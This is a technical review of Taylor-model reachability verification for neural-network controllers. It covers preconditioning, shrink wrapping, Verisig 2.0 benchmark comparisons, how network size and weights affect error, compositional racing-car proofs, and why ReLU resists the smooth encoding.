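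The derivation resolves an inconsistency in the published algorithm. Line 4 gives w the remainder QᵀI, as the formula requires, but line 6 gives it I. Suppose z₁ and z₂ in the example each have a remainder of ±0.1. For a = b = 1, the pair (z₁, z₂) can then be (2.1, 0.1), whose first rotated coordinate is 1.556. A remainder of ±0.1 on w₁ allows values only up to 1.514, so the model leaves out a pair that can occur. A program that followed line 6 literally could produce a false proof. The explanation in the text agrees with line 4, so line 6 is probably a misprint. *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs* (Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov, 2005) derives the corresponding rule for differential equations, which also applies the rotation to the remainder.

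The formula also holds only if Q is square. For a layer of 64 neurons whose inputs depend on four starting variables, M has 64 rows and four columns, so Q must be 64 × 64. Only four of the 64 rotated coordinates contain linear terms, and the other 60 contain what is left of the constants, the higher-order terms and the remainder.

The formula for w must also stay inside the range on which the error bound for the series of σ(Qw) is valid. Neher and colleagues give an example that breaks this condition. They take a Taylor model of eˣ that is valid for x between −0.693 and 0.693 and substitute a model of cos x, which reaches 1. At x = 0 the result is the interval [2.339, 2.662], which does not contain the true value, e, or 2.718. To fix this, they enlarge the range or rescale the variables before computing the error bound.

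It is hard to say how much accuracy the rotation gains inside a network. It gains nothing for a single neuron with a linear input. Interval arithmetic already finds the exact range of a + b, since each variable occurs only once, and computing the range through w₁ and w₂ gives the same [−2, 2]. With other weights, the rotation can give a wider range. Rotating a remainder and then rotating it back also enlarges it, because the tool has to put a box around it each time. In the example, ±0.1 becomes ±0.141 in the rotated coordinates and ±0.2 after rotating back.

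Neher and colleagues observed the same thing in a small nonlinear system, where rotating and immediately recombining the parts nearly doubled one of the two remainders. They recombined them immediately only to check the method. When they solve a differential equation, they keep the rotated part and the formula for w separate from one time step to the next, and the benefit builds up over many steps. After two steps, their remainders were still larger than those from plain Taylor models.

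Ivanov and colleagues recombine after every layer. They considered keeping the layers separate, but expected little benefit beyond the first layer because most of the variation would stay in the innermost formula. They report no run without preconditioning, so their experiments measure only the combined effect of all the changes.

### Shrink wrapping

Over a long run, the remainder can become a large part of the set, even if the tool bounds it carefully. Taylor-model arithmetic then works little better than plain intervals. Shrink wrapping replaces such a model with a polynomial that has no remainder and covers a slightly larger set.

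Suppose x = 0.5 + 0.1a ± 0.02, with a between −1 and 1, so x lies in [0.38, 0.62]. The model x = 0.5 + 0.12a′, with a new variable a′ between −1 and 1, has the same range and no remainder. It can give a tighter result when x occurs twice in a formula. For x − x, the old model gives ±0.04, because interval arithmetic treats the two errors as unrelated. The new model gives exactly 0, because the 0.12a′ terms cancel.

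Bünger (2017), in *Shrink wrapping for Taylor models revisited*, illustrates the same point with a square. If x = a ± 0.1, Taylor-model arithmetic puts x² between −0.21 and 1.21, although a square cannot be negative. After shrink wrapping, the range is 0 to 1.21. Bünger also notes that the evidence for the technique was only numerical, since nobody had published a complete analysis of why enlarging a set so often leads to smaller sets later.

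With one variable, the new set is no larger than the old one. With several, it has to be somewhat larger, because it must cover both the remainder, which is a box, and the polynomial, which describes a tilted or curved shape. The standard method, from Berz and Makino, again starts from C + Mx + N with a remainder I. It multiplies by the inverse of M, which turns the linear terms into single variables, and measures the remainder in these coordinates. It then multiplies the polynomial, apart from its constants, by a factor q slightly above 1.

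Neher and colleagues work through the pair

2 + 4a + ½a² ± 0.2,  1 + 3b + ab ± 0.1.

Dividing by 4 and by 3 turns the remainders into ±0.05 and ±0.033. The rule gives q = 1.1125, which is more than 1.05 because the higher-order terms bend the edges of the set. The new pair is 2 + 4.45a + 0.556a² and 1 + 3.34b + 1.11ab, without remainders. (The formula in *Verisig 2.0* multiplies only the higher-order terms by q. That can't be what its authors meant, because a model with only linear terms would then lose its remainder and gain nothing to cover it.)

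The rule for choosing q turned out to be wrong. Bünger gives a counterexample with the set of points (x, y + 0.1(x² − y²)) for x and y between −1 and 1 and a remainder of ±0.005. The rule gives q = 1.0069, but the enlarged polynomial set does not contain the point (0.995, 1.005), which belongs to the original set with its remainder. Multiplying by q moves every point straight away from the centre, which is not enough to cover the remainder near some corners of a curved set. Bünger's corrected method enlarges the range of the variables instead, which gives the polynomial p(qx) rather than q·p(x), and then checks a condition on the derivatives.

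The standard method also depends on inverting M, which fails for some systems. Neher and colleagues used COSY Infinity, the program from Berz's group, to run three linear systems, each with three variables that start between 0.999 and 1.001. The table gives the computed bounds on the first variable after 100 time units.

| System | Plain Taylor models | Shrink wrapping | QR preconditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
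| Shrinks at different rates | ±3.7 × 10²² | ±1.5 × 10¹¹¹ | 0.1456 to 0.1473 |
| Rotates | ±7.9 × 10³⁶ | 1.4922 to 1.4952 | 1.4922 to 1.4952 |
| Rotates and shrinks | ±9.2 × 10⁴³ | ±1.6 × 10¹⁰⁷ | 1.3459 to 1.3486 |

If a system shrinks faster in one direction than in another, the set becomes so flat that M is almost impossible to invert. Preconditioning avoids this problem because the inverse of Q is its transpose. These tests used differential equations, where the program keeps the rotated part separate over many steps, so they do not show that rotation works equally well inside a network.

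### The box version in Verisig 2.0

Ivanov and colleagues use a simpler form of shrink wrapping, which needs neither the inverse of M nor the rule for q. In their initial experiments, it was as precise as the standard one. It replaces the Taylor model of each variable with an interval and writes that interval as a linear formula in a new variable of its own. Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*, a paper that Ivanov co-wrote, state the formula precisely. If the i-th variable lies in [lᵢ, hᵢ], its new model is

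(lᵢ + hᵢ)/2 + ((hᵢ − lᵢ)/2)·a′ᵢ, with a′ᵢ between −1 and 1.

The 2021 paper centres the new model on the constant term of the old one. This is correct only if the range is symmetric about that term. For example, the model 0.5 + 0.1a + 0.05a² ± 0.02 has the range [0.43, 0.67], with width 0.24 and midpoint 0.55. An interval of the same width centred on 0.5 would end at 0.62 and miss the top of the range.

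The box discards every link between different variables. In the example of the tilted square, z₁ = a + b and z₂ = a − b become 2a′ and 2b′, with a′ and b′ independent, and the area doubles from 8 to 16. The sum z₁ + z₂ equals 2a and can't exceed 2, but the box allows values up to 4. For the racing car, a box doesn't record which headings go with which positions. A box also discards any curve in the set. It loses the connection to the original starting state too, since the new variables only describe where the system is within the current box.

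The loss grows with the number of variables. If a system had ten pairs of variables linked like z₁ and z₂, the box would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the volume of the true set. Le and colleagues therefore recommend box shrink wrapping only for systems with few variables.

Verisig 2.0 therefore replaces a model only if the remainder is larger than 0.000001 and larger than 1 per cent of the model's total range. The model 0.5 + 0.1a ± 0.02 meets both conditions, because its remainder makes up a sixth of the range. If the remainder were ±0.0005, or half a per cent of the range, the tool would not replace the model. Ivanov and colleagues used these thresholds in their experiments and give no derivation for them.

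A variant in the 2026 work loses less information about how variables depend on each other. It leaves the polynomial as it is and gives the remainder a new variable, so that 0.5 + 0.1a ± 0.02 becomes 0.5 + 0.1a + 0.02a′. The difference x − x is still exactly 0, and x keeps the dependence on a that it shares with other variables. But this adds a variable for each model, and every added variable slows the computation. Le and colleagues therefore later move the terms with the extra variables back into the remainder, which they call shrink unwrapping. They needed this for controllers that choose each command by running several steps of an optimisation, where the tool has to track the planned future commands as well as the plant.

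They tested this shrink wrapping on a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane and a cart balancing a pole, for five seconds each. Without it, the sets became too large for verification. The computations that used it took about 1.2 and 5.4 hours, from starting sets no more than a ten-thousandth of a metre wide.

### Rounding errors

A computer stores numbers with a limited number of digits, so it cannot compute a Taylor model exactly. Neher and colleagues describe the usual solution, which is to add each rounding error to the remainder. In their example with four-digit decimal numbers, the sum of x and 0.3333x is 1.3333x, which the computer has to store as 1.333x. For x between −1 and 1, the lost part is at most 0.0003, so the remainder grows by ±0.0003. The program also rounds the lower end of every interval down and the upper end up, so that the computed interval always contains the exact one.

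The new techniques add rounding errors. A computed Q is never perfectly orthonormal, so QQᵀ differs slightly from the identity and Qw differs slightly from z. Ivanov and colleagues note that the new remainder may have to be larger to cover this. They also note that computing the inverse of M introduces errors in standard shrink wrapping, so the remainder afterward is close to zero but not exactly zero, as in Bünger's method. A proof has to include these errors, even though a single rounding error in double-precision arithmetic is around 10⁻¹⁶ of the number in question, far below the threshold that triggers shrink wrapping.

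### Computing neurons in parallel

The neurons in a layer depend on the outputs of the previous layer but not on each other, so Verisig 2.0 can compute each neuron's Taylor series on a different processor core. Only this step runs in parallel. Flow* still computes the motion of the plant on one core.

The speedup from using more cores depends on how much of the computation comes from the network. For a test controller with three layers of 100 sigmoid neurons and a plant with three variables, Verisig 2.0 took 196 seconds on one core and 51 seconds on 40, a factor of 3.8. If the cores divided the parallel work perfectly, that work made up about three quarters of the total, and the remaining quarter would limit the speedup to a factor of about four on any number of cores. For the racing car, the time fell only from 3,654 seconds on one core to 3,411 on 40, which implies a parallel share of about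 7 per cent. This agrees with the earlier racing study, in which the car and its laser model took up most of the time.

### Ten benchmarks

Ivanov and colleagues compared Verisig 2.0 with Taylor-model Verisig, NNV and ReachNN* on ten plants and 17 controllers. ReachNN* is a successor to ReachNN that runs on a graphics processor. Six of the plants, B1 to B5 and Tora, have two to four variables. The other four are the cruise control, Mountain Car, quadrotor and racing car benchmarks from the earlier papers.

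The tool had to prove that the racing car does not crash. In the other benchmarks, it had to prove that the system reaches a goal region from every state in a given starting set. Each time in the table is in seconds and covers one starting set. For the racing car, this set is 5 millimetres wide, a fortieth of the full starting strip.

| Benchmark | Network | Verisig 2.0, 40 cores | Verisig 2.0, one core | Taylor-model Verisig | ReachNN* |
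|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | tanh, 2 × 20 | 38 | 48 | crashed | unknown |
| B1 | sigmoid, 2 × 20 | 40 | 49 | unknown | 69 |
| B2 | tanh, 2 × 20 | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| B2 | sigmoid, 2 × 20 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 32 |
| B3 | tanh, 2 × 20 | 32 | 43 | 98 | 128 |
| B3 | sigmoid, 2 × 20 | 36 | 47 | 98 | 130 |
| B4 | tanh, 2 × 20 | 9 | 11 | 23 | 20 |
| B4 | sigmoid, 2 × 20 | 10 | 12 | 24 | 20 |
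| B5 | tanh, 3 × 100 | 48 | 168 | unknown | unknown |
| B5 | sigmoid, 3 × 100 | 51 | 196 | 1,063 | 31 |
| Tora | tanh, 3 × 20 | 43 | 70 | 134 | 2,524 |
| Tora | sigmoid, 3 × 20 | 50 | 83 | 136 | 13,402 |
| Cruise control | tanh, 3 × 20 | 529 | 1,512 | unknown | crashed |
| Mountain Car | sigmoid, 2 × 16 | 48 | 52 | 33 | – |
| Mountain Car | sigmoid, 2 × 200 | 1,241 | 4,311 | unknown | – |
| Quadrotor | tanh, 2 × 20 | 636 | 697 | 703 | – |
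| Racing car | tanh, 2 × 64 | 3,411 | 3,654 | 52,021 | – |

A dash marks a plant that jumps between modes, which ReachNN* cannot handle. NNV has the same limitation. It proved none of the 13 cases it could attempt. It crashed on both versions of B4 and returned "unknown" on the rest.

Verisig 2.0 proved 16 of the 17 cases, and its predecessor proved 11. One of the five new proofs was for cruise control, which the older version had handled in 2020 with a different requirement, that the rear car keep a safe distance. The 2021 requirement was much stricter. After the braking manoeuvre, the front car's speed had to lie within a range 0.06 metres per second wide, and the rear car's within a range 0.14 metres per second wide. The older version's sets were too wide to fit within these ranges.

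The gain in speed is smaller than the headline figures suggest. According to the abstract, Verisig 2.0 is up to 21 times as fast as its predecessor. This comes from the sigmoid network on B5, with 1,063 seconds against 51. But the new tool had 40 cores for this run and the old one had one. On a single core, Verisig 2.0 took 196 seconds, which is 5.4 times as fast. (The paper also contradicts itself about this benchmark. The caption of a plot of the two tools' sets on it notes that the system does not reach the goal, while the table lists both tools as having proved that it does.)

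The single-core comparison matters more for a complete proof, because the older tool can also use 40 cores by working on 40 pieces of the starting set at once. For 40 pieces like the B5 case, Verisig 2.0 would take 196 seconds to run them all at once with one core each, and 2,040 seconds to run them one after another with 40 cores each.

Both versions solved 11 of the cases, and on these Verisig 2.0 was typically twice as fast on one core. The time for the quadrotor barely changed, from 703 seconds to 697, and the time for the Mountain Car network rose from 33 seconds to 52. Ivanov and colleagues explain that this network is so small that most of the computation goes to the plant.

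The racing car had the largest speed-up on one core, a factor of 14. As with the 2020 speed-up on this benchmark, smaller sets and less branching are a likelier cause than faster computation for the network. Shrink wrapping also replaces long polynomials with formulas of two terms, which makes the next steps of the plant faster to compute. Both effects probably contributed, but the paper has no measurements that separate them. If all 40 pieces of the strip took as long as this one, the full proof would take about 24 days on one core with the old version and 41 hours with the new one.

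The abstract also reports that Verisig 2.0 was 268 times as fast as ReachNN*, a result from the sigmoid network on Tora. On one core it was still 161 times as fast. ReachNN* samples the network across its whole input set, and the number of samples it needs rises steeply with the number of inputs. Tora has four inputs, the most of any plant on which ReachNN* finished.

On B5, which has three inputs, ReachNN* was faster. It took 31 seconds, while Verisig 2.0 took 51 on 40 cores and 196 on one. Sampling a wide network takes less computation than building a Taylor model for each of its 300 neurons. But on the tanh network for the same plant, ReachNN* returned "unknown" and Verisig 2.0 finished in 48 seconds. In every other case that both tools solved, Verisig 2.0 was faster even on one core.

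Ivanov and colleagues attribute NNV's failures to its star sets, which work best for ReLU networks. As in the 2020 comparison, the developers of Verisig ran all the tools themselves, but they published the code so others can repeat the experiments.

No tool verified the tanh controller on B2, although the plant has only two variables and the network has 40 neurons. Verisig 2.0 verified the sigmoid controller for the same plant in 8 seconds. It is still unknown whether the tanh controller misses the goal from some starting states.

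## How depth, width and weights affect time and error

The Verisig 2.0 benchmarks go up to three hidden layers and 200 neurons per layer. A proof for a larger network is feasible only if the computation is fast enough and the computed sets stay narrow enough. The time for one pass through a network depends mainly on the number of layers and neurons. The error depends mainly on the weights and on the width of the set that enters the network, so a proof can succeed for one network and fail for another of the same shape, even if both take equally long.

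### Mountain Car networks of increasing size

In 2018, Ivanov and colleagues trained Mountain Car networks with two to ten layers of 16 to 128 neurons. They counted a network as trained once it earned a reward of at least 90 in most test runs. They then timed Verisig on a single pass through each network, without the plant. Verisig had to compute the set of possible commands for a car at rest somewhere between −0.52 and −0.5.

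Verisig repeats the test with integer programming, which verification tools already used for ReLU networks. It encloses each sigmoid between two functions made of about 100 straight pieces. This leaves an error of around 0.0001 per sigmoid, which is about what one would expect, since a straight line over an interval 0.1 wide misses the sigmoid by at most 0.00012. Each piece needs a variable that can only be 0 or 1, so a 2 × 16 network has about 3,200 such variables and a 10 × 128 network has 128,000.

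The running time of integration-based Verisig grew linearly with the number of layers. Integer programming was faster on small networks and on large ones with few layers, but its time grew exponentially with depth. Its time was also erratic, as one nine-layer network took much less time than the eight-layer one, probably because the solver could exploit some special feature of that problem. Ivanov and colleagues advise caution about the solver's fast results, since nobody knows which network will trigger its worst case.

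For the 2020 journal article, Ivanov and colleagues ran a similar experiment with both the integration-based and Taylor-model versions of Verisig, and added networks with two layers of 100 to 1,000 neurons. Both versions' running time grew linearly with depth. Integer programming kept up with Taylor-model Verisig on small networks, but on larger ones it eventually became slower than even the integration-based version. The running time of all three methods grew more than linearly with width. Integer programming could sometimes handle even the widest networks, but Taylor-model Verisig was generally faster and more predictable.

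Ivanov and colleagues also varied the width of the starting set. This hardly changed the time for either version of Verisig, but integer programming slowed down sharply on a 2 × 128 network. On the 3 × 20 cruise control network, integer programming took more than an hour for most starting sets, and they stopped some runs after 24 hours. The five inputs of that network are linked because several depend on the same car's speed, but integer programming needs a separate interval for each input, so it also covers combinations that cannot occur.

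### Counting the operations

A rough count of operations accounts for most of this pattern. In Taylor-model Verisig, a layer of N neurons that follows another layer of N neurons needs two kinds of work:

- **Weighted sums.** Each of the N² weights multiplies a whole polynomial, and the tool adds up the results.
- **Sigmoid series.** For each of the N neurons, the tool substitutes a polynomial into the Taylor series, which means multiplying polynomials together.

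A polynomial of degree k in n variables has up to C(n + k, k) terms, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With six variables, as in the quadrotor model, the maximum is C(9, 3) = 84 terms at degree 3 and 210 at degree 4. With twelve variables, it is 455 at degree 3. The size of the plant therefore affects the time for every weight in the network.

When each polynomial has 84 terms, the weighted sum for one neuron takes 84N multiplications. A third-order series takes two polynomial products, each with up to 84 × 84 = 7,056 pairs of terms, or about 14,000 in all. The series accounts for most of the work while N is below about 170, so the time per layer grows roughly in proportion to N. In wider layers the weighted sums account for most of the work, and the growth approaches N². If a tool skips pairs whose combined degree is above 3, the weighted sums overtake the series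 at a much smaller N, because only 455 of the 7,056 pairs remain.

Mountain Car has only two variables, so its third-order polynomials have at most 10 terms. By the same count, the weights dominate from about 20 neurons upwards, and going from 100 to 1,000 neurons multiplies the work in a layer by about 85, close to the 100 that purely quadratic growth would give.

Each additional layer adds the same amount of work because the tool keeps the polynomials at a fixed order. Without this limit, a third-order series would triple the degree in every layer, reaching 59,049 after ten layers. The limit keeps the time linear in the number of layers but makes the remainder larger.

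For a given number of neurons, a deep and narrow network therefore takes less time than a wide and shallow one. A 10 × 100 network and a 2 × 500 network both have 1,000 neurons, but the deep one has 90,000 weights between its hidden layers and the wide one has 250,000. However, the deep network has more layers in which the error can grow.

Ivanov and colleagues note that memory requirements also increased substantially with width. A 2 × 1,000 network has over a million weights and offsets. Tools that verify networks without a plant have the same problem. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* addresses it with CoVeNN, which breaks the proof for one network into a sequence of smaller proofs, linked by assumptions that it computes and refines.

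### Width in Verisig 2.0

Ivanov and colleagues did not vary depth for Verisig 2.0, but they tested two Mountain Car controllers of different widths. On one core, the proof took 52 seconds for the 2 × 16 network and 4,311 seconds for the 2 × 200 network. Time grew by a factor of 83 when width grew by a factor of 12.5, which is less than the factor of 156 that quadratic growth would give. The comparison is not exact, because both times include computing the plant's motion, which takes up most of the 52 seconds.

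With 40 cores, verification took 48 seconds for the narrow network and 1,241 for the wide one. If the cores divided the parallel work perfectly, that work would take one core about 4 seconds for the narrow network and 3,150 for the wide one. Quadratic growth can't account for an increase of several hundred times.

Preconditioning may be the reason, because a layer has as many rotated coordinates as neurons, while the plant has only a few starting variables. A second-order polynomial has up to 153 terms in 16 variables and up to 20,301 in 200. The estimate is rough, though, because the parallel part for the narrow network is too small to measure well.

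The remaining work, which runs on one core, rose from about 48 to 1,160 seconds. Much of the increase probably comes from multiplying by the weights, computing the rotation and recombining the polynomials, since the plant's equations are the same for both controllers. This single-core work limits the wide network's speed-up to a factor of 3.7 on any number of cores.

### How weights enlarge the error

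The remainder formula for a single neuron extends to a rough rule for whole layers. If every output of a layer has a remainder of at most ±e, a neuron in the next layer with weights 1.5, −2 and 0.5 computes a weighted sum with a remainder of at most ±(1.5 + 2 + 0.5)e = ±4e, because interval remainders cannot cancel each other. In general, the factor is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in one row of the weight matrix. A denotes the largest of these row sums in the layer.

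The activation function then multiplies the error by its slope. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4 and that of tanh is at most 1. If s stands for this maximum and d for the new error from the Taylor series and the dropped terms, the remainder after the layer is roughly

e′ = s·A·e + d.

With A = 4, the factor s·A is 1 for a sigmoid layer and 4 for a tanh layer. Over three layers, the original error stays the same in the sigmoid network and grows by a factor of 64 in the tanh network. The new errors add 3d in the sigmoid network and (1 + 4 + 16)d = 21d in the tanh network. For e = 0.001 and d = 0.0001, the final remainders are 0.0013 and 0.066.

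This does not make tanh networks inherently harder to verify, because rewriting a tanh network as a sigmoid network makes the weights between its hidden layers four times as large and leaves s·A the same. The difference appears only when the weights are equal. In the Verisig 2.0 experiments, Verisig 2.0 and the Taylor-model version both proved the sigmoid case of the B2 benchmark and failed on the tanh case. The Taylor-model version did the same on B5, and the reverse never happened. But the sigmoid and tanh controllers were different networks, and on B5 they also had different goal regions, so these results only weakly support the rule.

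The rule can overestimate the growth because a neuron whose input is far from zero has a much smaller slope (0.07 for tanh at 2) and so passes on little of the error.

It can also underestimate the growth, because Taylor-model arithmetic multiplies a neuron's incoming error by |σ′(c)| + |σ″(c)|·r instead of the true slope. Here c is the midpoint of the neuron's input range and r is half its width. For c = 1 and r = 2, the factor is 0.197 + 0.182 = 0.38, which is more than the sigmoid's maximum slope of 0.25.

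Larger weights also increase the error bound by increasing d. Doubling all the weights of a neuron doubles the width of its input range, which can make the error bound of a second-order series eight times as large.

Width affects the error through the row sums. Training commonly starts from random weights with a typical size of 1/√N, which gives a row sum of about 0.8√N for a layer of N neurons. With 16 neurons, the row sum is 3.2 and a sigmoid layer multiplies the error by at most 0.8. With 200 neurons, the row sum is 11.3 and the factor is at most 2.8. Training changes the weights, so these numbers describe only the initial network, but they suggest why a wide network can amplify an error that a narrow one would shrink.

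### What the experiments found about error

Ivanov and colleagues plotted the remainder of the car's position over time for Mountain Car controllers of different sizes. As the rule predicts, the remainder grew much faster with the larger network between shrink wrappings, which reset it to zero. However, they warn that the remainder alone can be misleading, because it also depends on the size and shape of the true reachable set, which differ between controllers. They left a rigorous analysis of network size to future work, along with a study of how the number and size of layers and the magnitude and direction of the weights affect how easy a network is to verify.

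The 2020 comparison with integer programming has a similar problem, because Ivanov and colleagues could not measure the two errors in the same way. For the integer program, they compared the computed output range with a range estimated by sampling. For Verisig, they used the Taylor model's remainder, which leaves out any overestimate from bounding the polynomial. On the cruise control network, the integer program's error was about ten times that of Taylor-model Verisig, counting only the runs that finished, but the difference in measurement probably favours Verisig.

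In a closed loop, the error also grows from one command to the next. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with the same plant and starting set as B2, using Polar, a later tool that also approximates the network with Taylor models. From the third control step to the fourth, the network's remainder grew from ±0.98 to ±4.47, and the plant's grew from ±0.17 to ±0.46. The simulated states stayed close together, so almost all of this growth was over-approximation.

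Ivanov and colleagues split their starting sets by hand to limit this growth. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes branch and bound, which automates this splitting and continues until the result for every piece is conclusive. In the worst case, the number of pieces grows exponentially.

### Training controllers that are easier to verify

Since the weights matter so much, one can try to influence them during training. When Tian and colleagues compared their tool with Verisig 2.0, they started training with smaller weights to make the comparison fair, because Verisig 2.0's error would otherwise have been larger. All the controllers still reached the best reward for their task.

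However, if small weights keep s·A small in every layer, the output can change only slightly when the input changes. A controller that has to react sharply, such as one that steers around a tight corner, may need larger weights.

Tian and colleagues' method eliminates the network's error by adding a layer before training. This layer divides the state space into a grid of boxes and passes on only the edges of the box that contains the current state, so every state in a box leads to the same command. With a grid spacing of 0.1, for example, the state (0.35, 0.25) becomes the box from 0.3 to 0.4 in the first dimension and 0.2 to 0.3 in the second.

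To verify such a controller, the tool cuts the current set along the grid lines and runs the network once for each piece. It needs no Taylor model of the network, so weights, depth and activation function no longer affect the error. The tool must still over-approximate the plant's motion. The number of pieces can also grow exponentially with the number of steps. Tian and colleagues limit this growth by merging neighbouring boxes, which adds a little error. On seven benchmark tasks with two to six state variables, the extra layer lengthened training by 0.8 to 7.6 seconds, and the rewards were comparable to those of ordinary networks.

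Another option is to make verification part of the training objective. In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) compute reachable sets during training so that the training algorithm can calculate how each weight affects them. They add terms based on these sets to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. They aim to produce a controller that a fast, imprecise verifier can check while the system is running. In experiments with a quadrotor model and a unicycle model, the trained controllers reached their goals while avoiding obstacles, or stayed within a required region.

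### Proving a long drive one segment at a time

Even a small error per step becomes a problem in a long enough run. *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) divides a long drive into short ones and verifies each separately. The idea comes from Hoare logic, a method for proving programs correct part by part.

They use the model of the racing car with 21 laser rays. A track can be any sequence of five kinds of segment: a straight, a 90-degree turn to either side and a 120-degree turn to either side. Each segment has a pre-region, which is the set of states in which the car may enter, and a post-region, in which it must leave. The proof has to establish two conditions:

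- From every state in a segment's pre-region, the car reaches the post-region within a time limit and without a crash.
- Every state in a post-region lies in the pre-region of whichever segment comes next.

If the car starts in a pre-region, the two conditions together guarantee that it completes one segment after another, on any track and for any length of time. The first condition is an ordinary reachability problem, which Verisig solves. The second only requires changing coordinates from the end of one segment to the start of the next and then checking that one region lies inside the other, which doesn't involve the network.

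The method limits the error because each proof starts from the whole pre-region and carries over no remainder from the previous segment. It works only if the controller brings the car back into a narrow range by the end of every segment, however the car entered. The computed pre-region is 8 centimetres wide, and the car's heading may differ from the hallway's direction by at most a quarter of a degree. The earlier racing study allowed a strip 20 centimetres wide, but for only seven seconds.

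To find these regions, Ivanov and colleagues simulate runs from random states. If a run starts inside a pre-region and ends outside the post-region, the algorithm enlarges the post-region to include the end point. It enlarges the pre-regions in the same way, and fails if one would have to include a state from which the car crashed. These regions are guesses based on samples, so Verisig then has to verify them. Ivanov and colleagues enlarge the regions slightly for the proof, to leave room for over-approximation.

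Dividing the track also made training easier. Single networks with 64, 128 or 256 neurons per layer never completed a lap of the sample track. They trained one network for straights and 90-degree turns and another for 120-degree turns. For left turns, they mirror the laser scan and reverse the steering. It still took three or four attempts with different rewards before verification succeeded.

The car has no direct reading of which segment it is in, so further networks predict this from the laser scan. These predictions can be wrong because the laser reaches only five metres, and from further away a sharp turn can look like a straight. The proof therefore also covers the predictors, including cases where their errors lead to the wrong controller being used.

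For the turns, they split the pre-region into 1,000 pieces, each half a centimetre on a side. The table gives averages over the pieces.

| Segment | Pieces | Branches per piece | Hours per piece | Hours spent on the networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 degrees right | 1,000 | 8.2 | 5.8 | 0.31 |
| 90 degrees left | 1,000 | 6.8 | 7.1 | 0.35 |
| 120 degrees right | 1,000 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 0.58 |
| 120 degrees left | 1,000 | 14.6 | 11.4 | 0.53 |
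| Straight, entering | 20 | 1.4 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| Straight, repeating | 1 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.002 |

The networks accounted for only about 5 per cent of the time. The total depended mostly on the number of branches, each of which took roughly an hour. Some pieces had more than 70 branches and took over 60 hours. The 120-degree turns were the hardest, partly because more rays can hit different walls there. They also require sharper steering, and Ivanov and colleagues write that the network's sensitivity to small changes in its input amplified the approximation errors. The four turns add up to about 36,500 hours of computing, or 19 days if the 80 cores were always busy.

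Most of the 1,000 pieces are needed because the modelled controller acts only every 0.1 seconds, so the car may already be up to 24 centimetres into a segment when the controller first responds. Without this uncertainty, 20 pieces per turn were enough, and each took between two and three hours on average.

In another version, the controller receives the car's position and heading directly and always knows which segment it is in. This system needed only 24 pieces per turn, even though its pre-region was 30 centimetres wide. The whole proof took about four hours of computing, and the left turns followed by symmetry. The laser and the predictors account for most of the difference between four hours and four years, although the two versions also used different controllers.

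A straight can have any length above a minimum, so one proof over a fixed time isn't enough. Ivanov and colleagues proved that the car reaches a certain set of positions and headings after entering the straight, and that from anywhere in this set it returns to the set further along without leaving the permitted range. The second proof took about two and a half minutes, and its result can be applied repeatedly to cover a straight of any length.

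An inductive invariant is a set of safe states that the system cannot leave in a single step, so proving this for one step covers any length of time. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) reports such proofs for ReLU controllers from 2 × 32 to 2 × 1,024 neurons. Checking the whole system at once took about a minute for the smallest networks and reached a one-hour limit for the larger ones. Dividing the check into parts took a few seconds at every size. The one exception to the proofs was a 2 × 128 network, for which the method showed that the property was false.

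*Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives* (2022) presents a method that takes a set of trained controllers and searches for a sequence of them that provably completes a larger task, such as visiting several places in order. As with the track segments, no single network has to learn the whole task.

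## Why the method covers sigmoid and tanh but not ReLU

Every controller in the Verisig experiments uses sigmoid or tanh neurons, although Ivanov and colleagues describe ReLU as "arguably the most common activation function in use today". The 2018 version excludes ReLU because ReLU does not solve a suitable differential equation. The Taylor-model versions exclude it because its slope jumps at zero. Neither obstacle applies to smooth functions in general, so the method could cover more than the two functions the tool supports.

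### Which functions the 2018 encoding could handle

For any activation function a, the proxy function in the 2018 encoding is g(t, x) = a(tx), and the chain rule gives

ġ = x·a′(tx).

The encoding works as before if the right-hand side is a polynomial in the automaton's variables. For the sigmoid, a′ is a polynomial in a. Other functions need one or two helper variables with their own equations.

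Softplus, ln(1 + eᶻ), is a smooth curve that stays close to 0 for very negative inputs and close to z for large positive ones. Its derivative is the sigmoid. With the helper h = σ(tx), the equations are

ġ = x·h,  ḣ = x·h·(1 − h),

starting from g = ln 2 and h = 0.5. For x = 2, h rises from 0.5 to 0.881 while g rises from 0.693 to 2.127, which is softplus of 2.

Swish is the product z·σ(z). The same helper and the product rule give

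ġ = x·h + t·x²·h·(1 − h),

starting from g = 0. The clock t is already a variable of the automaton.

GELU is z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random variable is below z. The derivative of Φ is the bell-shaped density φ, and φ′(z) = −z·φ(z). With c = Φ(tx) and p = φ(tx), the equations are

ṗ = −t·x²·p,  ċ = x·p,  ġ = x·c + t·x²·p,

starting from p = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399, c = 0.5 and g = 0.

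The helper variables make the automaton larger. Each neuron needs two variables with sigmoid, three with softplus or Swish, and four with GELU. For layers of 64 neurons, the total goes from 130 variables to 194 or 258, which is still within the few hundred that Flow* could handle. The equations for Swish also contain products of five variables instead of three, so Flow* would probably have more error to bound.

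### What happens with ReLU

For t ≥ 0, the proxy function of ReLU is max(0, tx) = t·max(0, x), so

ġ = max(0, x).

The rate is constant during the run, but it is not a polynomial in x, and helper variables cannot fix this. If the equations and starting values are polynomials in x, the solution at t = 1 is an analytic function of x, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. An analytic function that is zero on an interval is zero everywhere. ReLU is zero for all negative inputs but not for positive ones, so no such system can produce it.

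A hybrid automaton can still represent ReLU with two modes, one with ġ = x for x ≥ 0 and one with ġ = 0 for x ≤ 0. It doesn't need to integrate, since a jump can copy x into the neuron's value or set the value to zero. Each branch is then exact. But if the computed range of x contains zero, Flow* has to follow both branches.

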